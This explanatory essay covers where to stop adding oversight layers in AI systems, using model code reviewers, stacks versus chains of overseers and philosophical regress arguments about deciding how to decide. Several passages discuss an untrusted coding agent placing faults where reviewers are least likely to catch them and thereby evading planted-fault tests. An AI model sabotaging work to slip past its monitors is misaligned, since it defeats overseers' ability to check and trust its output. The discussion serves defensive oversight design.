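# Where layers of oversight within an AI system should stop

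## What is an oversight layer, and why is it unclear where to stop adding them?

Many AI systems contain oversight layers, which are parts that supervise other parts of the same system. For example, one model may criticise another's answer, or a controller may decide how long a search should run. The idea is older than language models. Computer scientists have worked for decades on metareasoning, in which programs reason about their own reasoning, and psychologists have also studied how people monitor their own memory and thought. Language models have made the subject more pressing. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an automated code reviewer that OpenAI trained because coding systems were producing more code than people could thoroughly check. But a model that checks code can also be wrong. The obvious remedy is to add another model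 to check the first, but that model can be wrong too, so it is hard to say where to stop adding layers.

### A coding agent and its two reviewers

Suppose a company maintains its billing software with a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. An engineer asks for a new feature, and the agent writes a change that looks up a customer's record and reads an address from it. Another model, the reviewer, reads the change and reports a missing null check, meaning that the code doesn't handle customers who have no record and will crash on them. A second reviewer, also a model, then examines the report. The first reviewer may be right, or the check may already exist in a file it never opened, in which case the report is wrong.

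The coding agent works at the object level because it does the task itself. Both reviewers work at the meta-level because they examine the system's own output rather than customer billing. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) makes the same distinction, classifying reasoning by what it is about rather than how the system carries it out. Meta-level work therefore does not need a separate model. For example, the coding agent is already reasoning at the meta-level when it pauses to split its task into steps. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, add a "ground level" underneath, where the agent acts on the world, and reserve "object level" for the thinking that selects those actions. This extra distinction matters little for oversight, so "object level" can cover both.

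*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) applies to language models a model that the psychologists Nelson and Narens published in 1990. In their model, monitoring carries information up from the object level to the meta-level, and control carries decisions back down. In the billing example, the reviewer receives the text of the change and sends back an instruction to fix it or leave it. The meta-level holds a representation of the object level, but the object level doesn't need one of the meta-level.

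An oversight layer is a meta-level part that checks, directs or can overrule the part below it. A program that only logs the agent's reasoning does not qualify. It is less clear how separate the layer has to be from the part it oversees. Perlis (2008), in *There's no me in meta—or is there?*, contrasts "hierarchical" arrangements, where the observing part is distinct from what it observes, with "loopy" ones, where the two can be the same. The two reviewers look hierarchical on a diagram, but they can be less separate in practice. Trębacz and colleagues note that OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks.

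### What a layer is for

People add oversight layers for at least three purposes: to decide how much effort to spend, to catch honest errors, and to guard against a part of the system that nobody has good reason to trust. One layer may serve all three, but each purpose gives a different reason to add another layer, and so a different difficulty in deciding where to stop.

Setting effort means deciding, in the words of Cox and Raja, "what and how much reasoning to do". Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a commercial example, in which a large or complex change gets more reviewing agents and a deeper read while a trivial one gets a light pass. The choice matters because an average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, but assessing the change first also takes work. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Automated Machine Learning,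 Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* that an agent with limited resources must decide how to use them, and that making this decision uses some of those same resources. In long tasks, according to *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the controller may need several steps, its own tools and its own memory. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a survey of such systems, mentions that a layer above the controller could weigh the controller's overhead against the improvement it brings. That layer would have overhead too. At some level, deciding how hard to think uses more resources than thinking a little too long, so adding another layer to set effort is no longer worthwhile.

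Two rates measure how well a layer catches honest errors. Its miss rate is the share of bad cases that it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), these are the shares of buggy programs that a code reviewer accepts and of correct programs that it rejects. Engineers also often quote recall and precision. Recall is the share of bad cases caught, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and it depends on how common faults are.

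Suppose, for example, that the coding agent writes 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and the reviewer misses 10% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It catches 45 faulty changes and flags 95 good ones. Although the reviewer judges 90% of the changes correctly, only 45 of its 140 reports are right, a precision of 32%. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent that receives a false report may modify working code and break it.

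Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for when a finding is worth raising at all. Its value is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a true finding saves an hour, a false one does half an hour's damage, and an engineer needs ten minutes to verify either. At 32% precision, the average finding loses about 11 minutes, and the company would do better to switch the reviewer off. If the second reviewer removes 80 of the 95 false reports and mistakenly removes 5 of the 45 true ones, the average remaining report saves about 25 minutes. That is a strong case for a second layer, but 10 of the 50 faulty changes now get through, up from 5. The natural remedy is a third reviewer to catch the second one's mistakes, but it will make some of its own. When the reviewers' errors are honest, the stopping problem is to find the level at which a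 new layer introduces as much error as it removes.

Trębacz and colleagues want code checked whether its bugs were introduced "accidentally or intentionally", but guarding against an untrusted component makes different demands on a reviewer than catching honest mistakes. An agent working against its overseers can place a fault where the reviewer is least likely to notice it, so a miss rate measured on ordinary bugs may greatly understate how often the reviewer would miss sabotage. The preferred balance between misses and false alarms can also change. OpenAI accepted lower recall to give its engineers fewer false alarms, which makes sense for everyday bugs but less so for sabotage, where one miss could do serious harm.

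If the company distrusts the coding agent because of how its developers trained it, the same doubt applies to a reviewer that is the same model. A different model has limits of its own. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that an evaluator can certify only as much as its ability to tell cases apart allows, and that certifying this limit would take a sharper evaluator with the same problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation: "A finite tower always has an uncertified top." A larger budget does not settle where to stop in this case, because adding more reviewers that are themselves in doubt does not make the chain trustworthy.

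### Depth, breadth and repetition

Adding another check can mean several things. Adding depth means putting a layer above another layer, as with the second reviewer. Adding breadth means putting more checks at the same level, such as a security reviewer and a performance reviewer reading the same change. Repetition means running the same check again.

Real systems mix these. Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, describes several agents that read a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue, and a verification step that then tests their candidate findings against what the code does. The parallel agents are breadth and the verification step is depth. Running the whole review again on the unchanged code would be repetition.

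The three help in different ways. Repetition helps when the reviewer's answers vary by chance, because a bug it missed once may turn up on the next pass. It does not help with a kind of bug that the reviewer cannot recognise. Breadth can help there if the added reviewers do not all miss the same kinds of bug. Mahran proves, for an idealised model of evaluation, that an added monitor improves the whole set's ability to distinguish cases only if it can tell apart two cases that no existing monitor can.

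Budget and diminishing returns limit how much breadth and repetition are worth adding, but neither settles who checks the reviewers. Adding depth puts another layer above the reviewers to check them, but then it is unclear who checks that layer. The question of where to stop is therefore mainly about depth.

### Stacks and chains

Oversight layers form a stack when several sit above the same piece of work and each checks the one below. A stack provides redundancy because a bad case passes only if every layer misses it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a layer of treaty verification as a set of mechanisms that can complete the whole verification alone, so three stacked layers give threefold redundancy. If three layers each miss one bad case in ten and their misses are independent, one bad case in a thousand gets through, but the misses are unlikely to be independent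 if the layers are copies of one model.

The rule also assumes that any layer can stop a change on its own. In the invented numbers above, the second reviewer could only remove reports from the first reviewer's list. As a result, five faulty changes that the first reviewer had caught went through. A second reviewer with only this power also cannot catch faults that the first one missed. Two layers may therefore offer less protection than one, depending on what the upper layer can do.

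A chain of overseers differs from a stack in that each system, once overseen, oversees the next. Suppose the company's engineers carefully vet this year's coding agent and then use it to oversee next year's stronger one, which will in turn oversee the one after that. If the engineers wrongly approve the first agent, its approval of the second is worth little, and so is every later approval. A single failed link is therefore enough to break a chain, whereas a stack fails only if all its layers do. If three independent links each hold 90% of the time, all three hold only about 73% of the time. Extra layers protect a stack under good conditions but make a chain more likely to fail, so advice on how many to use means little unless the reader knows which arrangement it is about.

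### The regress

The argument that there is no natural place to stop a stack runs as follows.

1. The coding agent's change may be faulty, so nobody should rely on it without a check.
2. The reviewer, another fallible model, supplies the check.
3. The reviewer's verdict may also be wrong, so relying on it unchecked is open to the same objection as relying on the change unchecked.
4. The reason for adding the reviewer is therefore a reason for adding a second reviewer, whose verdict may be wrong in its turn.
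5. The same reasoning applies to every further layer of the same kind.
6. Any system that someone builds has finitely many layers, so its top layer has no layer to check it.

This is a regress, a series in which each step calls for another of the same kind. Step 4 is probably the weakest point, because the same objection need not be equally strong at every level. If wrong reviews are rarer or less harmful than wrong changes, the case for another layer weakens at each level until another is no longer worth adding. Some philosophers and decision theorists also hold that it can be rational to stop without first deciding to. Neither reply helps much with an untrusted part, where the doubt can be as large at the fifth layer as at the first.

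Some regresses are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers. Every number has a successor, so the series never ends. Few people find this troubling, because there is no reason to think that the numbers should end, and three does not depend on four to be a number.

In the encyclopedia's example of a vicious regress, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. If the line ended, Anne's sugar would have come from the last person, who would now be a bag short. If it never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar that nobody has given up. A regress looks vicious when each member has the feature in question only by getting it from the next. Some philosophers dispute this, replying that the next borrower is a good explanation for each borrower's bag, and that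 the only thing left unexplained is why there is any sugar in the line at all. On their view, whether the regress is vicious depends on what one wants to explain.

A second reviewer can give a company grounds for relying on the first, but it doesn't make the first more reliable. A reviewer that catches nine bugs in ten does so whether or not another model checks its reports. If the company relies on the first reviewer only because the second approves it, on the second only because a third does, and so on, adding layers still leaves the company without grounds for relying on any of them. If it has independent grounds for relying on some layer, a few layers may be enough.

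An outside check, meaning evidence of a layer's reliability that does not come from another layer of the same kind, can supply such grounds. One source is a proof checker, which mechanically tests every step of a formal proof. Another is a problem whose answer is already known. A third is a planted fault. For example, OpenAI tests Auto-review, a layer that approves or denies actions by its coding agent Codex, partly on synthetic cases because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. A person at the top of the stack is not automatically an outside check. Anthropic sensibly leaves the final approval of a change to a human, but Mahran includes human evaluators among those whose limits only a sharper evaluator could certify.

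In the billing example, an engineer could plant 100 known faults in old changes and count how many the reviewer reports. If it reports 88, the company can estimate the miss rate at about 12% without relying on the second reviewer. But this estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, and a coding agent trying to get something past its reviewer would have good reason to choose a different kind.

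## Must a decision-maker first decide how to decide?

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, ranks options by their average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. It also assumes that people know everything that follows logically from what they know. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the theory requires the person to compute it before betting, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) starts from this question.

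Deciding how much to think also takes thought, which threatens a paradoxical regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the basic problem, D₀, the options are sums of money. But the saver could deliberate before choosing a sum, perhaps with a spreadsheet or a rule of thumb, so a fuller description, D₁, includes ways of deliberating. D₂ adds ways of choosing between the spreadsheet and the rule of thumb, and D₃ adds ways of choosing among those. Each description seems to improve on the one before it just as D₁ improved on D₀.

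Thorstad notes that the effort needed to decide how to decide rises rapidly with each level, while the benefits shrink. But finding out that a level isn't worth the effort would apparently require deliberating at the next level up.

### Subtracting the cost of thinking

The obvious way to allow for the cost of thinking is to subtract it from the value of the result. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, explain why this fails as a general solution. Write U(p) for the value of a plan p and C(p) for the cost of evaluating it. A perfectly rational agent picks the plan with the highest U(p). An agent that engages in metareasoning picks the plan with the highest

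U(p) − C(p).

If we call this difference U′(p), the agent now has to maximise U′(p), which is a task of the same form as the original one. Evaluating U′(p) also lowers the agent's utility by some amount C′(p), so the agent should maximise U′(p) − C′(p) instead, and so on. At each level, the agent subtracts the loss from evaluating the previous quantity but not the loss from evaluating the new one.

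Ortega and colleagues add that the new problem is typically harder than the old one. Suppose three savings plans are worth 70, 80 and 90 to a saver, and evaluating them costs 5, 5 and 30. The net values are 65, 75 and 60, so the saver should take the second plan and never evaluate the third. But a saver who knows that the third plan is worth 90 has already done the evaluation that costs 30. The saver could use rough expectations instead of exact figures, as theories of the value of computation do, but forming them also takes some effort.

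Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot fully understand its own resources for deliberation. They object to treating metareasoning as the formal answer to limited rationality, but not to using it in practice. In their own model, the agent ignores the resources that thinking uses. It searches for the plan with the highest U until it is interrupted at a moment it could not predict, then acts on the plan it has. An observer can describe the outcome as the best trade-off between value and some penalty for deliberation, but the agent never calculated that trade-off.

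One version of this agent draws options at random, favouring those it already expects to be good, and takes the first that passes a partly random test. A parameter, α, sets how demanding the test is. In a simulation with a million options, a higher α led to better choices, with diminishing returns, while the number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to α. The model avoids the regress because the agent doesn't choose α, which Ortega and colleagues treat as a summary of whatever limits the agent has. If the agent could set α itself, choosing a good value would again be a decision about how much to think.

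### Does the regress discredit optimisation?

Herbert Simon, the economist most closely associated with bounded rationality, argued that people with limited time and memory often do better to "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough. He still accepted optimising as one way of being rational. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), Mongin goes further, arguing that optimising is sometimes irrational. His argument is based on the regress and uses a simplified version of a model he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988.

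The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that it is absurd to call an act intelligent only because intelligent planning came before it, since the planning would also need intelligent planning, and so on without end. Mongin replies with an example of a harmless regress from game theory. Players have common knowledge of the rules if they all know them, all know that they all know them, and so on forever. Nobody rejects the idea because it involves an infinite regress, and it has an equivalent definition that does not mention infinity. For Mongin, a regress of decisions is harmless if it settles, meaning that from some level upwards each level leads back to the decision of the level below.

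The model shows how a regress can fail to settle, using a firm whose only input is labour. Suppose the optimal, profit-maximising rule is "make 100 units if wages are low and 60 if they are high" (the numbers are invented). The firm pays programmers the same wage as its other workers to work out this rule, and Mongin assumes that a rule containing more distinct decisions costs more.

On a day of high wages, the simpler rule "make 60" gives the same profit as the original rule and costs less to program, so a firm that counts programming costs should use it instead. On a day of low wages, the firm should use "make 100". The firm now has a higher-level rule, "adopt 'make 100' if wages are low and 'make 60' if they are high". This rule also contains two distinct decisions, so once the firm counts its cost, it should replace that rule with a simpler one too. The same thing happens at every level.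 Mongin proves that, on these assumptions, the regress never settles unless the original rule prescribed the same output at every wage.

In this example, the output on a high-wage day is 60 at every level, and only the rule for arriving at it changes from one level to the next. In other cases, counting the programming costs would change the output too. The proof also depends on wages affecting the cost of every level. Mongin acknowledges that the regress would behave quite differently without that link, and describes the result as an argument rather than an impossibility theorem.

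The rule's failure to settle matters, on Mongin's view, because a principle of choice should be "reflectively coherent", meaning that it gives the same answer whether a person applies it only to the circumstances or also to the way they are applying it. A person has good reason to drop a principle that recommends against its own use. Economists might reply that they only want to predict behaviour. Mongin allows that reflective coherence may not matter for prediction, but it does matter for the claim that optimising is rational.

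A stronger objection is that real people reason through only a few levels, so what would happen at the hundredth is irrelevant. Mongin answers that if people optimise up to level three and no further, the theory that they are optimisers is false, or at least incomplete; if they also optimise at the higher levels without being aware of it, the theorist has to specify costs for those levels, and the regress returns. This answer works against an economist who insists that people optimise at every level. It does little against someone who says that people optimise over a few levels and then stop, but that person has already given up the view that Mongin is attacking.

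Mongin denies that every principle of choice faces this regress, so the regress could still be a special reason to reject optimisation. Mongin gives the example of a routine that optimises up to some level and above that always keeps the rule it has. This routine settles by design, but Mongin concedes that it may be grossly inefficient, because it can settle on a bad rule as easily as on a good one. Reflective coherence is at most a minimum requirement, and it does not determine the level at which a sensible routine would stop optimising.

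### A model in which the regress ends

Lipman is more favourable to optimising because he treats the regress as a problem of description. Economists often model limited rationality by assuming that people choose the best decision procedure given the time and effort thinking takes. This looks inconsistent, because people who can't find the best action may not find the best procedure either. Lipman argues that the inconsistency disappears once the model includes everything the person is unsure about and every way they could reduce that uncertainty.

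Suppose someone can take $100 or gamble. The gamble pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The number is written in front of them, so in one sense they know what the gamble pays, but they have not worked it out.

1. The initial options, D₀, are to take the money or to gamble. The model represents the person's uncertainty with two possible states of the world, one in which the number is prime and one in which it is not. One of these states is logically impossible, but the person doesn't know which.
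2. The person can also compute, for example by testing whether the number is prime. A decision procedure says what to do first and what to do after each possible result, whether that is to compute more or to act. The set of procedures, D₁, contains everything in D₀, because acting immediately is also a procedure.
3. The person may be unsure about the new options, such as how long the test takes or whether their calculator can run it. The model adds states to represent this uncertainty. It leaves the person's view of the original options as it was.
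4. The added uncertainty makes further procedures possible, such as finding out how long the test takes before starting it. These go into D₂, which brings more uncertainty and so leads to D₃.

Lipman then asks whether this process ever reaches a fixed point, where the set of options already contains every way of resolving the person's uncertainty about those same options, so there is nothing left to add.

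Combining all the finite levels generally still leaves out some of the person's options. For example, once a model contains every finite level, the person could investigate something at level 0, then something at level 1, then level 2, and so on without stopping. This procedure does not belong to D₁₀ or any other finite level, because each of those covers only finitely many levels of uncertainty.

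Lipman's solution is to keep adding levels, numbered with transfinite ordinals. These extend the counting numbers, beginning with ω, the first number after all the finite ones, and continuing with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Lipman adds the missing procedures at level ω + 1, then the uncertainty they bring, and continues through the larger ordinals.

The process ends because the number of branches in a procedure is limited. Each computation has a limited range of possible results, and any path through a procedure reaches each step after finitely many others. The resulting limit on branches may be infinite, but it does not rise with the level. The ordinals have no upper limit, and some are so large that no procedure has enough branches to draw on levels all the way up to them. Every procedure possible at such a level already appeared at a lower one, so the set of options stops growing.

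The exact condition uses an ordinal's cofinality, the length of the shortest increasing sequence of smaller ordinals whose limit is that ordinal. Lipman proves that the set of options stops growing at a limit level if the level's cofinality is larger than both the number of branches in any procedure and a bound on how many parts of the person's uncertainty a single computation can use. Without the bound on computations, no fixed point would exist, because there would always be more possible computations than the states could describe. Numbering the levels with whole numbers is enough only under tighter restrictions, such as when each computation has finitely many possible results and uses a limited, finite number of parts of the uncertainty, and each procedure takes a limited number of steps.

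The last step is to assume that the person takes whichever option in this final set seems best to them. Lipman regards this assumption as nearly unavoidable, since it is hard to see why anyone would choose something else. The economist works through the levels to describe completely what the person thinks they could do, but the person does not have to work through them.

Thorstad objects that the higher the levels go, the less the problem resembles one that people with limited minds really face. A partial answer is that only the economist has to work through the levels. But the finished model still lets the person in it see every option, including procedures that draw on infinitely many levels.

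The theorem is of limited use to someone who wants to design a decision-maker, because it shows that a suitable set of options exists but not how to construct it. It also takes the person's perceptions as given, however inaccurate they are, whereas a designer has to produce them. Lipman calls the origin of such perceptions an important and difficult problem, and gives an example of how sensitive they can be to the order of the options. A player with 45,000 strategies will probably notice that the first is worse than the second, but may miss this if the better one is in row 20,000.

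The transfinite level at which the options stop growing is not a recommended number of levels to build, and the theorem does not identify a point at which to stop thinking. Some doubt remains even at the fixed point, because, as Lipman points out, no procedure in the model can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

### What makes it rational to stop?

People constantly act without first choosing a method of choosing, so it is reasonable to ask, as Holly Smith does in the subtitle of her chapter *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), "Is There a Regress Problem?" The answer depends on what the problem is. Lipman's theorem is about whether a complete description of the decision exists. Someone could accept the theorem and still wonder why a saver who thinks for ten minutes and then picks a sum has acted sensibly.

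Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the second approach. In daily life people stop deliberating at some finite point, and the problem is to explain why this is rational. Lin argues, roughly, that stopping is justified once further deliberation about how to decide is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available actions. If an hour's work on a spreadsheet would obviously leave the saver thousands better off, picking a sum at once is a mistake. But if it's unclear whether comparing different spreadsheets would help, the saver may go ahead with the one they have.

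This sets a fairly low bar for stopping, which is attractive because the saver doesn't have to show that more thought would be a waste. One objection is that somebody still has to judge whether more thought would be clearly better, and that judgement could be wrong or could itself take thought. If stopping is rational only when the person has first checked that the condition holds, the regress returns. Requiring only that the condition hold avoids the regress, but then people can stop rationally without being able to tell that they have.

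Thorstad compares two common strategies before offering a third. One is to call an action rational if it comes from a rational way of deciding. Simon took this view, and Thorstad reads Lipman and Mongin as extending it to the regress of deciding how to decide. It explains how a person can sensibly book a mediocre hotel room after a quick search, but it has trouble with cases where good thinking habits produce a bad answer.

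Thorstad's example is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many intelligent people say ten cents, but the right answer is five. They may have managed their thinking reasonably, since checking every quick answer would take too much effort and any sensible policy lets some mistakes through. But their belief is still a bad one, and so is the reasoning that led to it. Anyone who judges everything by the highest level of thought has to call both rational. Defenders of this strategy could reply that they are judging the person and not the answer, but that seems to concede that there are two separate things to judge.

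Another strategy is to weaken the standard, so that an action only has to be good enough. The philosopher Jon Elster used this idea against the regress, proposing that at some level people should stop deliberating and satisfice. Thorstad objects that the weaker standard permits too much. It would allow a person selling a house to refuse a higher price that came with no delay or risk, simply because the lower price was satisfactory. Thorstad also argues that satisficing does not end the regress, because the person still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at the options, and can deliberate about both.

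Thorstad prefers to keep the demanding standard but apply it separately at each level. An amount to save is rational if no other amount has a higher expected value. A way of deliberating is rational if no other way has a higher expected value once its costs are included. A rational way of deliberating can therefore lead to an irrational choice. This makes sense of the economist Frank Knight's remark that sometimes "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", because in such cases the quick way of deciding is rational even if the resulting choice is not.

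On this view, people face several decision problems at once, but probably only at the first few levels, because they have no real options at the higher ones. Where they do have options, the best choice may be to do nothing. Thorstad suggests this is true of "twelfth-order deliberation", which would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worthwhile. People don't need elaborate theories of their own minds to handle the levels they do face, because they can often rely on a feeling that an answer is right or that something is off.

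This is probably the most direct reply to the regress. Each level has its own standard, so a decision can be rational without approval from the level above. But this leaves no overall verdict, so a saver whose sound rule of thumb leads them to save the wrong amount has deliberated rationally and acted irrationally, and it isn't obvious what they should do next time. Thorstad's standards also determine which choice is correct but don't give the saver a way to find it.

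### When the standard itself is in doubt

A similar regress arises when people are unsure which standard to apply. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney considers someone who cannot decide between Kantian and utilitarian ethics and faces a choice on which they disagree. Several philosophers have proposed higher-order norms for such cases. One is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be true. Another is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, adding up the probabilities of all the theories that allow it. These norms can also disagree, and a person who is unsure which to follow seems to need a third-order norm. This version of the regress would trouble even someone with unlimited time and intelligence.

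One reply is that the levels can converge on a fixed point. Suppose a person must choose between a certain 45 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. They give equal credence to two rules for valuing an uncertain option. One takes the average, which is 50. The other is more cautious and gives two-thirds of the weight to the worst value and one-third to the best, which comes to about 33. The rules disagree about whether to gamble. If the person then applies the same two rules to their uncertainty about the rules, treating 50 and 33 as the possible values, the averaging rule gives about 42 and the cautious rule about 39, so both now favour the certain 45. Another round gives 40.3 and 39.8, and the values keep closing in on 40.

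This works in general if there are finitely many rules, if small changes in their inputs cause only small changes in their outputs, and if the person applies the same rules at every level. The rules must also value an uncertain option strictly between its best and worst possible values. Continuing through the transfinite levels, as Lipman did, allows some of these conditions to be relaxed.

The requirement to stay strictly between best and worst is the weak point. Suppose the person gives 99% credence to the averaging rule and 1% to a rule that values everything at its worst. The averaging rule's figure for the gamble falls from 50 to 49.5, then to about 49, and eventually towards 0, so a rule the person considers very unlikely determines the answer. If they also give some credence to a rule that values everything at its best, the range never narrows. The reply therefore helps only people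 who are already certain that such extreme rules are wrong.

Tarsney argues that the regress is a reason to accept that at least one norm applies to people whatever they believe about it. If every norm applied only to those who accepted it, a person with doubts at every level would have no rational way to choose anything, which is hard to believe. Some philosophers conclude that the true moral theory applies to everyone regardless of belief. On that view, if eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for the eater, even a person with compelling arguments that it is seriously wrong ought to eat it.

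To avoid this result, Tarsney gives the special status to only one higher-order norm, the enkratic principle (roughly, that people should act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do). A person torn between two moral theories can then take both into account, and the principle applies even if they are not certain of it. The strongest objection comes from those who would exempt the moral theory instead. They can ask why, if one norm can apply to a person who sincerely rejects it, that norm should be the enkratic principle. Tarsney accepts that any solution has to exempt some norm, and defends the choice of the enkratic principle by arguing that it has support apart from the regress. Tarsney also counts Lin's account of when to stop deliberating as a theory of this kind, with a standard that applies whether or not the person believes in it.

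## When is another level of deliberation worth its cost?

A program that plays a board game under a clock may overlook a good move if it stops searching too early, and if it stops too late it has less time for the rest of the game. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of the search as a decision in itself. They defined the value of computation as the expected improvement in a decision from a piece of reasoning, minus the loss from the time it takes. The program keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

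The philosophical replies to the regress try to explain why stopping can be rational at all. A designer can use the value of computation more practically, to compare the benefit of another level of deliberation with the time and computation it would take.

### What a computation is worth

Suppose an agent has to choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 14 or 2. B averages 8, so an agent that thinks no further takes A. A computation that costs 1 would reveal what B is worth. The agent would then switch to B if it is worth 14 and stay with A if it is worth 2, for an average result of 12. The computation raises the average by 2 and costs 1, so its net value is 1 and the agent should run it.

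All of that gain comes from the chance that the computation will change the agent's choice. If B were worth 9 or 2, the agent would take A whatever the computation showed, so running it would waste 1. However unsure an agent is about something, it has no reason to think about it if the result wouldn't change its choice.

The idea builds on the theory of the value of information. According to *Selecting Computations* (2012), Matheson used that theory in 1968 to show that choosing computations is a decision problem like any other. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the approach to the board game Othello. Their program valued each search step as if it were the last before moving. They showed that this assumption is "untenable in general", but the program still soundly beat a standard search method that evaluated positions in the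 same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

### Deliberation as a decision process

Later work describes deliberation as a metalevel decision process. In *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), the states are the agent's beliefs, and the actions are the computations it could run, plus one action that ends deliberation. Each computation updates the agent's beliefs and brings a negative reward equal to its cost. Ending deliberation brings the expected value of the best choice given the agent's current beliefs. The agent always takes the action with the highest value of computation. This value is zero for ending deliberation, so the agent stops when no computation has a positive value.

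The difficulty is that the exact value of a computation includes everything the agent would sensibly compute afterwards. Calculating it means planning the rest of the deliberation before starting, which usually takes far too long. Russell and Wefald's shortcut looks only one computation ahead:

value of one more step = expected value of deciding after it − value of deciding now − cost of the step.

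The one-step rule, which values each computation as if it were the last, works when each computation helps less than the one before. It stops too soon when one computation can't change the decision but two could. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. In their model, evacuating a city costs 1, failing to evacuate a city that is hit costs 20, and each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage. Leaving a city alone has an expected cost of 2, so the manager evacuates by default. If a simulation shows the city safe, the chance of damage falls to 5% and the expected cost of staying falls to 1, the same as evacuating. One simulation therefore can't improve the decision, and the one-step rule gives it no value. After a second safe result, the expected cost of staying is about 0.67, which is a third of a unit less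 than evacuating. Both simulations come out safe about 86% of the time, so together they are worth about 0.29 before subtracting their own cost.

Another shortcut is to train a policy in advance to choose which computations to run. Callaway and colleagues estimate the value of a computation from quantities that are easier to calculate. These include the gain from a single further step, which is usually too low, and the gain from knowing everything, which is too high. Training finds the mixture of these quantities that leads to the best decisions after subtracting a penalty for computation. They tested the method on small problems in which an agent picks one of two to five uncertain options. The learned policy scored 0.654, against 0.660 for the best possible policy, 0.60 for the one-step rule and 0.20 for an agent that always thought as long as it could.

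Metareasoning also takes time, and Callaway and colleagues counted that time in the tornado case. The manager had 24 hours, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The policy took a few milliseconds to choose which simulation to run. Even when they allowed the policy 3.6 seconds, the manager lost at most one simulation, and the better choice of simulations more than made up for that loss. The scenario is hypothetical, and the method requires an exact model of how each computation changes the agent's beliefs. The calculation also leaves out training time, which is reasonable only if the manager uses the policy many times.

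### What can a third level recover?

In the example of options A and B, the object level chooses between the options and can run the computation. A second level, the controller, decides whether to run it. A third level would decide when to consult the controller.

Suppose that half of all problems are like the one above and that in the other half the computation brings no benefit and results in a net loss of 1. An agent that always computes gains 1 in half the problems and loses 1 in the others, for an average of 0. An agent that never computes also averages 0. A perfect controller, which runs the computation only where it helps, averages 0.5 per problem. If consulting the controller reduces each result by 0.2, the average falls to 0.3.

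The third level cannot make the computation more informative or make a useless one useful. At best, it could give the agent the controller's benefit without its cost, which would raise the average back to 0.5. It can therefore recover at most 0.2, and it is worth having only if it costs less than it recovers.

| Arrangement | Average net gain | Most that all further levels could add |
|---|---|---|
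| Never compute, or always compute | 0 | 0.5 |
| Perfect controller costing 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Controller right 90% of the time, costing 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Perfect controller, plus a third level that skips it in easy cases | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The last row covers the case where 40% of problems carry an obvious sign that the computation is useless. A third level that checks for this sign uses 0.02 per problem and saves 0.2 whenever it finds the sign, because the controller doesn't have to run. The average saving is 0.08 per problem, or 0.06 after subtracting the 0.02 for the check.

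More generally, let V* be the average result with a perfect controller that costs nothing, and let Vₙ be the actual result with n levels, after all costs. Adding levels above the controller can never bring the result above V*, so together they can add at most

V* − Vₙ.

This gap consists of what the existing levels cost and what they lose through mistakes. The limit applies to all further levels combined, so even infinitely many levels above the perfect controller could add at most 0.2 per problem. In Callaway and colleagues' test with several options, the learned policy was within 0.006 of the best possible score, so a third level could have recovered almost nothing.

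Another level is worthwhile only if the gap is large and the new level can identify, with little computation, which cases the level below is getting wrong or wasting effort on. If the controller always thinks too long, the designer can change its settings once instead of running another level every time. If the controller's mistakes look like its correct decisions, a third level can't tell them apart. The case for a third level is strongest when the controller is unreliable or uses a lot of computation, and its failures are easy to recognize. Even then, improving the controller may take less effort. A controller with a cost of 0.2 must be right 70% of the time to break even, and one that does worse probably needs replacing rather than supervising.

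The same reasoning applies to a layer that catches errors, with false alarms counted among its drawbacks. The gap is then the damage from the errors that still get through, which may be large even after several layers. But this reasoning assumes that someone can estimate the gap, and any estimate is doubtful when a component may be hiding its faults.

### How hard is the controller's problem?

The example assumes that a perfect controller is available for 0.2. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) examined how hard a controller's task can be by analysing three problems that most real metareasoning systems would have to solve in some form.

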